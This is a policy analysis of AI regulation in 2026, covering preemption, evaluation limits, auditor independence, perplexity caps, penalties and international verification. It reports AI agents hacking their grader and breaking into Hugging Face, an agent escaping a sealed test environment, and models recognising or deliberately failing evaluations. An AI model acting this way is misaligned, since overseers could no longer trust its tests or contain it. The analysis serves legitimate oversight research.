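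Opponents worry that federal preemption would block state legislatures, the only ones that have acted. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would turn the current minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes both.

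The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but Trahan's summary mentions no expiry date. The act would override state rules on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and it targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

For a fast-changing technology, the timing of preemption matters as much as its scope. If state laws lapsed when the president signed the bill, companies might have no binding safety framework for a year, because the federal one wouldn't be due yet. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began. An expiry date would also help by forcing Congress to revisit the law. Without one, many mistakes would last until Congress fixed them, contrary to Collingridge's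 advice.

### What Washington did in 2026

In early June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill later that month to put the federal AI standards office into law.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites reports that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of the senators'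 motivation.

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. Two days later, Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to pass. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

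Yet on 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed the accord with six AI companies. He could move quickly because the accord was voluntary and didn't need a vote in Congress. In this episode, disagreement was a bigger obstacle than slow procedure. California shows that a legislature can write and pass a disclosure law in nine months when enough of its members want one.

The election may not end the disagreement. Democrats won control of Congress, but a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push legislators towards lighter rules, and welcomes this. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard but won't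 end the patchwork of state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. By early September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed only the bill's referral to two House committees the day it was introduced. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Emergency laws

Optimists can point out that Congress moves quickly in a crisis. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) cites the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. The Treasury sent Congress its plan for a bank rescue on 20 September 2008, and President Bush signed a $700 billion version 13 days later. In March 2020, President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion two weeks after declaring a national emergency.

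Both laws came after the damage had begun. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press. Waiting for a shock can work for AI if the first one is survivable, such as a large cyberattack, but not if it is a permanent loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in was a survivable warning, and four months later Congress had passed no AI safety law.

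Emergency laws are also better at spending money than at restraining an industry. The rescues of 2008 and 2020 relied on agencies and payment systems that already existed, and the companies receiving the money had no reason to resist. New limits on banks took much longer. Congress's 2010 financial reform included the Volcker rule, which limits banks' speculation with their own money, but regulators did not finish the rule until December 2013, and banks had until July 2015 to comply. Legislators could save some of this time by drafting an emergency AI law in advance, but they would still need people who could enforce it.

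### Leaving the details to an agency

Congress can also pass a general law early and let an agency fill in the details as AI changes. An agency that already has the power it needs can act quickly. On 16 September 2008, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG without waiting for a new law, using a power Congress had given it in 1932.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would work similarly. But a standing power is useless if the official who holds it won't use it, as when the FAA left the 737 MAX flying after the first crash. The Secretary of Commerce works for the president, who could keep the Secretary from acting if he or she considered the danger a hoax. The bill would make this problem worse by barring every other federal official from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

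Ordinary rules take longer than emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules, which is ambitious because the department must publish drafts and consider public comments. Congress set many similar deadlines in its 2010 financial reform. Three years later, regulators had missed about three-fifths of the deadlines that had come due, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies can also sue over the rules, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

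An agency can also adapt only as far as its law allows. The FRONTIER Act would let the department raise the 10²⁶ compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare small companies as computing got cheaper. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match today's 10²⁶ model in two years with an eighth of the computation. The new model would fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

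### Duties that begin with a capability

A law can also impose a duty that starts when a particular event happens, instead of on a set date. Legislators might decide now that any company whose model can help a beginner make a biological weapon must restrict access to it. They wouldn't need to predict when such a model would appear, and the rule would hardly affect companies that never built one. The EU's AI Act already has a simpler trigger. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ operations.

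Computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide but much harder to measure, so a capability trigger needs a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at capability *D*, a company tests its models every *m* months, and it needs *r* months to put safeguards in place. If capability doubles every *T* months, a model could score just below the trigger at one test and keep improving for *m* + *r* months before the safeguards are ready. The trigger must therefore be no higher than *D*/2^((*m* + *r*)/*T*).

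With quarterly tests, three months to respond and a four-month doubling time, the trigger has to be about a third of the dangerous level. If AI research sped up and capability doubled every two months, it would have to be an eighth. A company would then face restrictions on many models that were still harmless, and would have good reason to lobby for a higher trigger. The law could reduce the margin by forbidding any use of a model that reaches the trigger until the safeguards are ready. This would remove the response time, *r*, from the formula, and with a four-month doubling time the trigger could rise to about 60% of the dangerous level.

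Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would identify its own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. This lets the thresholds change quickly, but a company about to reach one could be tempted to move it.

### Danger before release

Most product laws apply when a company sells something. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This works for ordinary products that can't hurt the public while they are still in the laboratory, but a superintelligent system could escape, or help its owners seize power, before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Companies also have a strong reason to use their best model internally first, because it can speed up their work on the next one.

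During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that was grading them, so the company was apparently still testing or training them. A law that applied only to released AI would probably not have covered them.

The FRONTIER Act handles this better than most laws. Verifiers would have to assess the risks of internal use, and the Secretary could suspend it. A company would have to report a critical incident, including one inside the company, within 72 hours of learning of it. Large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of their internal risks every three months.

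Three months between reports may be too long if AI is doing most of the research. A company that trained a new generation every six weeks would build two in that time, and officials might first read about a dangerous model after the company had already replaced it. The department could ask for more frequent reports, but the bill allows a different schedule only if the company proposes it in writing. With a 90-day wait between generations, the longest Amodei proposed, even a quarterly report would reach officials before the next generation existed.

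## Can regulators tell whether a system is safe and make a company stop?

A timely report helps only if officials can judge whether the system it describes is safe and stop the company if necessary. They can't yet do either reliably. The two problems are connected because most legal powers require evidence of danger, which AI safety research often can't provide.

### What tests can establish

Evaluators and auditors examine AI systems in several ways, and even a good result leaves something open.

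| Examination | Question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What can the system do? | Whether better prompts or tools would bring out more |
| Alignment evaluation | What does it try to do when it has a choice? | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests |
| Safeguard evaluation | Would monitoring and security stop it if it misbehaved? | Whether a more capable system could evade them |
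| Audit | Did the company do what it promised? | Whether its promises were enough |

Capability tests are better at proving danger than safety. A model that completes a dangerous task can clearly do it, but one that fails may have had a bad prompt or too little time, or may have failed on purpose. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this was partly an expert opinion based on trends and information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder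 to measure.

Alignment tests also can't rule out rare but serious misbehaviour. If a system behaves well in 10,000 tests, its true rate of serious misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the same arithmetic as in a drug trial. At that rate, a billion tasks would produce about 300,000 incidents. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system can't distinguish between them.

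A system that recognises tests can make them almost useless. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerously misaligned, and that an aligned system would always pass. If a misaligned system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If it would pass 80% of the time because it usually recognises tests, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. If it would always pass, the chance stays at 10%.

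Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects models to become more aware of evaluations and the main current methods of auditing alignment to deteriorate further.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

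Anthropic concluded in its August report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also argued that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because earlier models had not shown it. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its conclusion depends heavily on those two claims.

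Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

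The verdict is fairly reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about superintelligence, because a superintelligent system would not have the limitations that made those models safe.

The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. But METR's more thorough work found a similar gap between conclusions and evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found neither the argument nor the evidence adequate to support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. In November, after METR gained extensive access to private data, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models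 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is not much use to a regulator if informed evaluators can't tell whether models have crossed it.

The public can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgement. She thinks most talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try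 to undermine human control.

### Who should choose the auditor?

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

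METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, so its income didn't depend on pleasing Anthropic. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, had ten business days to test the model, and let the company review and edit its summary. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access could be tempted to soften its conclusions. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it has resisted this temptation, but a reliable system shouldn't depend on evaluators having unusual integrity.

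The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. A control group of 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

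- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of their false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

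This is a strong reason for governments to assign and pay evaluators, instead of letting AI companies hire their own as the White House accord does. Governments should also have a second team repeat part of the evaluators' work, and guarantee both teams access to the companies' models by law. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

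The lesson from Gujarat has limits. The researchers changed several things at once, so the main comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Gujarat also had many qualified auditors, whereas random assignment achieves little if only two or three organisations can evaluate a frontier model. A second team could catch a false reading in Gujarat because smoke has a correct measurement, but no instrument can show who is right when two competent evaluators disagree about whether a model is secretly misaligned.

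Researchers can partly check how well evaluators work by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether they find it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only query the model, as METR did with Mythos 5.1. Experiments like this could show which evaluators and methods to trust, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

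### A limit on perplexity

Governments might have more success limiting how capable systems become than measuring how safe they are. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a way to limit capability using a measure called perplexity.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each one from those before it. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

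loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower values mean better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss of OpenAI's models falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman built on this idea by calling for shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*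 (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures in response and offered to work on shared measures. But he objects to using loss as a limit because it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and so misses much of what makes models capable. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning. He also considers loss easy to game.

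OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over roughly that period, the time horizon of the best models rose from a few minutes to several hours. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

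A shift towards reinforcement learning could also make AI more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, which can teach it to cheat whatever measures the results, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in the Hugging Face incident.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have lower perplexity per token. Two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. A regulator could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same secret text.

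Kaplan's other objections are harder to fix, so perplexity would work best alongside direct tests of capability and limits on reinforcement learning. It does have one advantage over counting computation, which is that if a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the model's perplexity falls even if the company uses no more chips.

### Who has to prove what?

Companies sometimes stop voluntarily. Constantin reports OpenAI's claim that it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment. But a company can withdraw a promise to stop. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, according to a list by Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company's own policies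 therefore can't replace the power of someone outside the company to make it stop.

Governments can require companies to get permission in advance, ask a court to stop them, or make them pay for harm afterwards. When the evidence is uncertain, the choice among these methods can decide the outcome, because it determines who has to prove what.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, while in court it usually falls on the government. In a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Suppose the best evidence gives a new model a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A judge who applied that standard would probably let the company continue, but a licensing agency that required proof that the risk was below 0.1% would refuse permission.

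Courts can issue a temporary order within a day, so the main obstacle is proof. METR's finding that a model had "plausibly" crossed a warning threshold would be far too weak to show that a catastrophe was likely. Congress could set a lower standard of proof for AI, or let an agency act first and defend its decision in court later, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Officials who can't tell safe systems from dangerous ones will license some dangerous systems and refuse some safe ones. Companies will complain about wrongful refusals, but nobody may notice a dangerous approval until it is too late. An agency that licenses training must also decide before there is a model to test, so it has to rely on forecasts. Loss may be more useful for these forecasts than as a limit because, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

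Liability leaves the decision to the company, which usually knows more about its systems than any official. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal scholar Steven Shavell argued that this knowledge favors liability, but that regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or may escape a lawsuit. Both considerations apply strongly to frontier AI, so regulators have to obtain the companies' knowledge and use it themselves to prevent the worst harms.

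### Compute thresholds and open-weight models

Before regulators can use any of these powers, a law has to specify which models it covers. Many laws do this by setting a threshold for the computation used in training. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risks. A company can estimate the computation before training, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models.

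More efficient training makes these thresholds less effective. At $2 per chip-hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a company could train an equally capable model four years later for about $2 million. A regulator could lower the threshold at the same rate, but would then have to supervise every developer able to spend $2 million on training.

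Companies can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its large R1 model. One of the small models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. A threshold that counted only the small model's own training would exclude the larger model's training, which contributed to the small model's abilities. A training threshold also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, although many models give better answers when they use more of it.

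A compute threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine closely than for judging which are dangerous. It works best while only a few very large training runs can produce the most capable systems, which is still the case.

A regulator can order a company to switch off a closed model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from thousands of private computers, whatever threshold the rules set. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards takes a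 tiny fraction of that.

Regulators would therefore have to act before a developer publishes the weights and test what the model can do without its safeguards. Controls on closed models alone may not delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for long. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed ones on average. But open weights also let outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission, which is a good reason to allow them unless the model could cause a catastrophe.

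### When it pays to break the rule

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

probability of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a large company could gain $2 billion by skipping required safety work and releasing a model early, it would keep 99.95% of that gain after paying the maximum penalty for one violation, even if punishment were certain. The state would have to prove more than 2,000 violations before complying would be more profitable.

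EU law is much stricter. A company that breaks the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For this company the maximum is $1.5 billion, so it would still earn $500 million by breaking the rule even if it were certain to be fined. The Act's highest fines, up to 7% of revenue, are for banned practices such as social scoring. If they applied here, the maximum would be $3.5 billion, which would deter the company only if its chance of being fined were above 57%.

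The table gives the penalty at which the company would just break even.

| Chance of punishment | Break-even penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | 4% |
| 50% | $4 billion | 8% |
| 25% | $8 billion | 16% |
| 10% | $20 billion | 40% |

Besides fines, a company may obey because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or the resignation of its best researchers. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market, which could cost the company more than the fine. If Europeans accounted for a fifth of the company's revenue, it would lose $10 billion in sales over a year, though it would save the cost of serving those customers. But withdrawal wouldn't necessarily stop the company from using the model internally.

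The gain could also be much larger than $2 billion. If breaking a rule raised a $1.4 trillion company's value by 1%, its owners would gain $14 billion. No fine in current California or EU law comes close to that for a company of this size.

Governments could raise the maximum fine or confiscate whatever a company gained by breaking the rule. They could also increase the chance of catching violations by rewarding whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At 10%, an employee who exposed a violation that led to a $1.5 billion fine would get $150 million. Executives could also face personal penalties. Since 2002, an American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts has risked up to 20 years in prison.

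### Requiring a method that nobody has

Nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system reliably, or how to check that someone has done it, so even a government with excellent auditors and severe penalties couldn't make companies do either. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, Boeing could make the plane's MCAS flight-control software compare two sensors, because engineers already knew how.

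In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The two views are consistent because people can still check much of what current models do, but may not be able to check the work of a system that understands the subject far better than they do.

If Anyone Builds It quotes Google's chief executive as calling the risk that AI wipes out humanity "actually pretty high" and arguing that a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally. But if governments respond by demanding safe superintelligence, researchers will still need to discover how to build it.

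Governments have sometimes forced companies to invent what the law required. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut major pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, although no carmaker had a practical way to do it. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and carmakers met the main targets in the early 1980s after several delays. A similar law might push AI companies to spend much more on alignment. However, regulators could measure exhaust, chemists already understood the basic reactions, and a car that failed the test didn't endanger civilisation. A company that failed to align a superintelligent system, by contrast, might believe it had succeeded.

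The best reply is that a regulator can refuse permission without knowing how to make a system safe, as Frances Kelsey did when she kept thalidomide off the American market. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy made a similar case in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca. He wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence first, and then work out sensible rules for less powerful AI that has both good and harmful uses.

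How much a delay improves safety depends on what researchers do with the time. Suppose they have a 10% chance each year of discovering a reliable method of alignment. A one-year delay would give them a 10% chance of success before anyone could build superintelligence, and a five-year delay would give them about 41%. If the delay halved their annual chance to 5% by keeping them from studying the most capable models, five years would give them only about 23%. A government that refuses permission should therefore also pay for alignment research and let researchers work on capable models under strict security.

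The regulator also needs a clear standard for when to approve a system. Without one, it might block a safe system indefinitely or give in once companies and voters lost patience. It could base the standard on experiments in which researchers deliberately plant faults in models. For example, evaluators might have to find hidden misalignment in 29 such models in a row before companies could train anything more capable. If their true detection rate were only 90%, they would have less than a 5% chance of passing. Such a standard would be far better than the companies' current assurances, although success with weaker models might not carry over to a superintelligent one that understood the experiment.

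## Can rival governments restrain their companies together?

A regulator can refuse permission only to companies under its jurisdiction. If American officials block a dangerous system, a Chinese company can still build one like it. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments resumed talks about the risks of AI, but neither has agreed to slow its companies down.

### When one country is stricter than the rest

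Regulatory flight happens when a company moves abroad to escape strict rules. An AI developer can train a model wherever it finds enough chips and electricity, so a small country with strict rules might lose its AI companies without making anyone safer. Pollution rules raise the same worry. In a 2017 review, the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that countries with stricter environmental rules lost some trade, jobs and factories, but that the effects were small. Strict AI rules could have a larger effect because AI research is easier to move than a steelworks, although a gigawatt data centre is also hard to move.

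A large market gives a government some power over foreign companies. The EU's AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever the developer trained them. But companies can stay out of that market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model for images and text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable rules. Meta still built the model. Such rules can protect customers from a product, but they do little against a superintelligent system that escapes from a laboratory on another continent.

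The United States has less reason than most countries to fear that its AI companies will move abroad, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and Washington can ban exports of those chips. Its main worry is that a Chinese company will take the lead while American ones wait. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

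### Two games between countries

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race. The table shows one country's score for each combination of choices, and the other country faces the same scores. The two games differ only in how much a country gains by racing while its rival holds back.

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
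| Race, in the first game | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in the second game | 3 | 2 |

In the first game, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival restrains, a country gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. So both race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Companies in a race face the same kind of problem, but they have a government that can bind them all, and countries have no equivalent. Neither country can rely on the other's promise to restrain, because each would do better by breaking it.

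In the second game, the best choice depends on what the rival will do. If the rival restrains its companies with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is more than two thirds. Both countries may still race, but only because they don't trust each other enough. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Here a believable promise is enough to secure restraint, because a country that expects its rival to keep the promise has no reason to cheat.

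### How detection and fear change the scores

Verification can turn the first game into the second. Suppose a country that races in secret has a chance *d* of getting caught early, in which case its rival races too and both get 2. Secret racing is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. That is less than 4 when *d* exceeds one third, and it falls to 3 when *d* is two thirds. Detection also protects the honest country, which gets 2 instead of 0 when it catches the cheat.

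Fear of catastrophe can have the same effect. An Anthropic safety researcher quoted by ABC News puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 10%. Suppose a government believes one country racing alone would create a risk of that size, and scores the catastrophe at −15. The value of racing alone then falls from 5 to 3 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15). But the catastrophe would also hit a country that had held back, so the value of restraining alone falls too, from 0 to −1.5. Much then depends on whether a second country joining the race adds to the danger.

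| Change to the first game | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Restraint is better if the chance that the rival restrains exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds chance of detection | 3 | 1.3 | 2 | 40% |
| 10% risk, however many race | 3 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 64% |
| 10% risk with one racer, 20% with two | 3 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 9% |

A government that distrusts its rival may as well join the race if the danger is the same however many countries take part. But if each country that joins adds to the danger, racing is nearly as bad as falling behind, and even a small chance of cooperation justifies restraint. Two laboratories racing to build systems that neither can control probably create more risk than one, partly because each has less time for precautions.

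Both governments have to share the fear, however. If one sees the second game while its rival still sees the first, the rival will race, and the other government will expect this and race too. Leaders' beliefs about the risk therefore matter more here than its actual size.

Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which helps because a country that cheats on an AI agreement can expect tariffs or sanctions later. But that threat is weak if the country expects superintelligence to make it too powerful to punish.

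### What inspectors could check

Akash Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some, such as satellite images and whistleblowers, don't require the suspected country's permission. Others require inspectors on the ground or special features in the chips. A determined government could hide something from each of them.

| Target | How to check it | What a government could hide |
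|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them at the few factories that make them, then track where they go | Smuggled chips, old stock and new domestic factories |
| Data centres | Satellite images, then visits by inspectors | Many small sites, or one inside an ordinary-looking building |
| Power use | Grid records and heat seen from above | Private generators, or a site that poses as another industry |
| Training | Inspect records and samples that the chips have saved | Better algorithms, and copies of stolen models |

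Chips are the most promising place to start. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A country that doesn't already have advanced factories would find it difficult to make these chips secretly on a large scale.

Large training runs also need a lot of power. Training a leading model today takes about 10²⁷ operations. The next table shows how long 10²⁷ operations would take on Nvidia H100 chips, which each draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

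| Chips | Power | Time to do 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts | 1 month |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes, so foreign intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing it. A site with 10,000 chips uses no more electricity than a large factory and would be much easier to disguise, but with today's training methods it would need eight years to match today's leading models. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimated, by the end of 2028 a site that size could do it in about a year. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

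Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors could rerun short stretches of that training to check that it produces the snapshots. This could work without showing inspectors the whole model, but both countries would have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

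Building inspections cannot reveal a better algorithm in a researcher's head or a stolen model on a hard drive, and either would let a cheater advance with fewer chips. Verification could therefore probably work for a few years while frontier AI still needs enormous data centres, which may be long enough to matter. It is much less likely to work for decades.

### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The most advanced chip Chinese companies can now buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that China was "probably many years behind".

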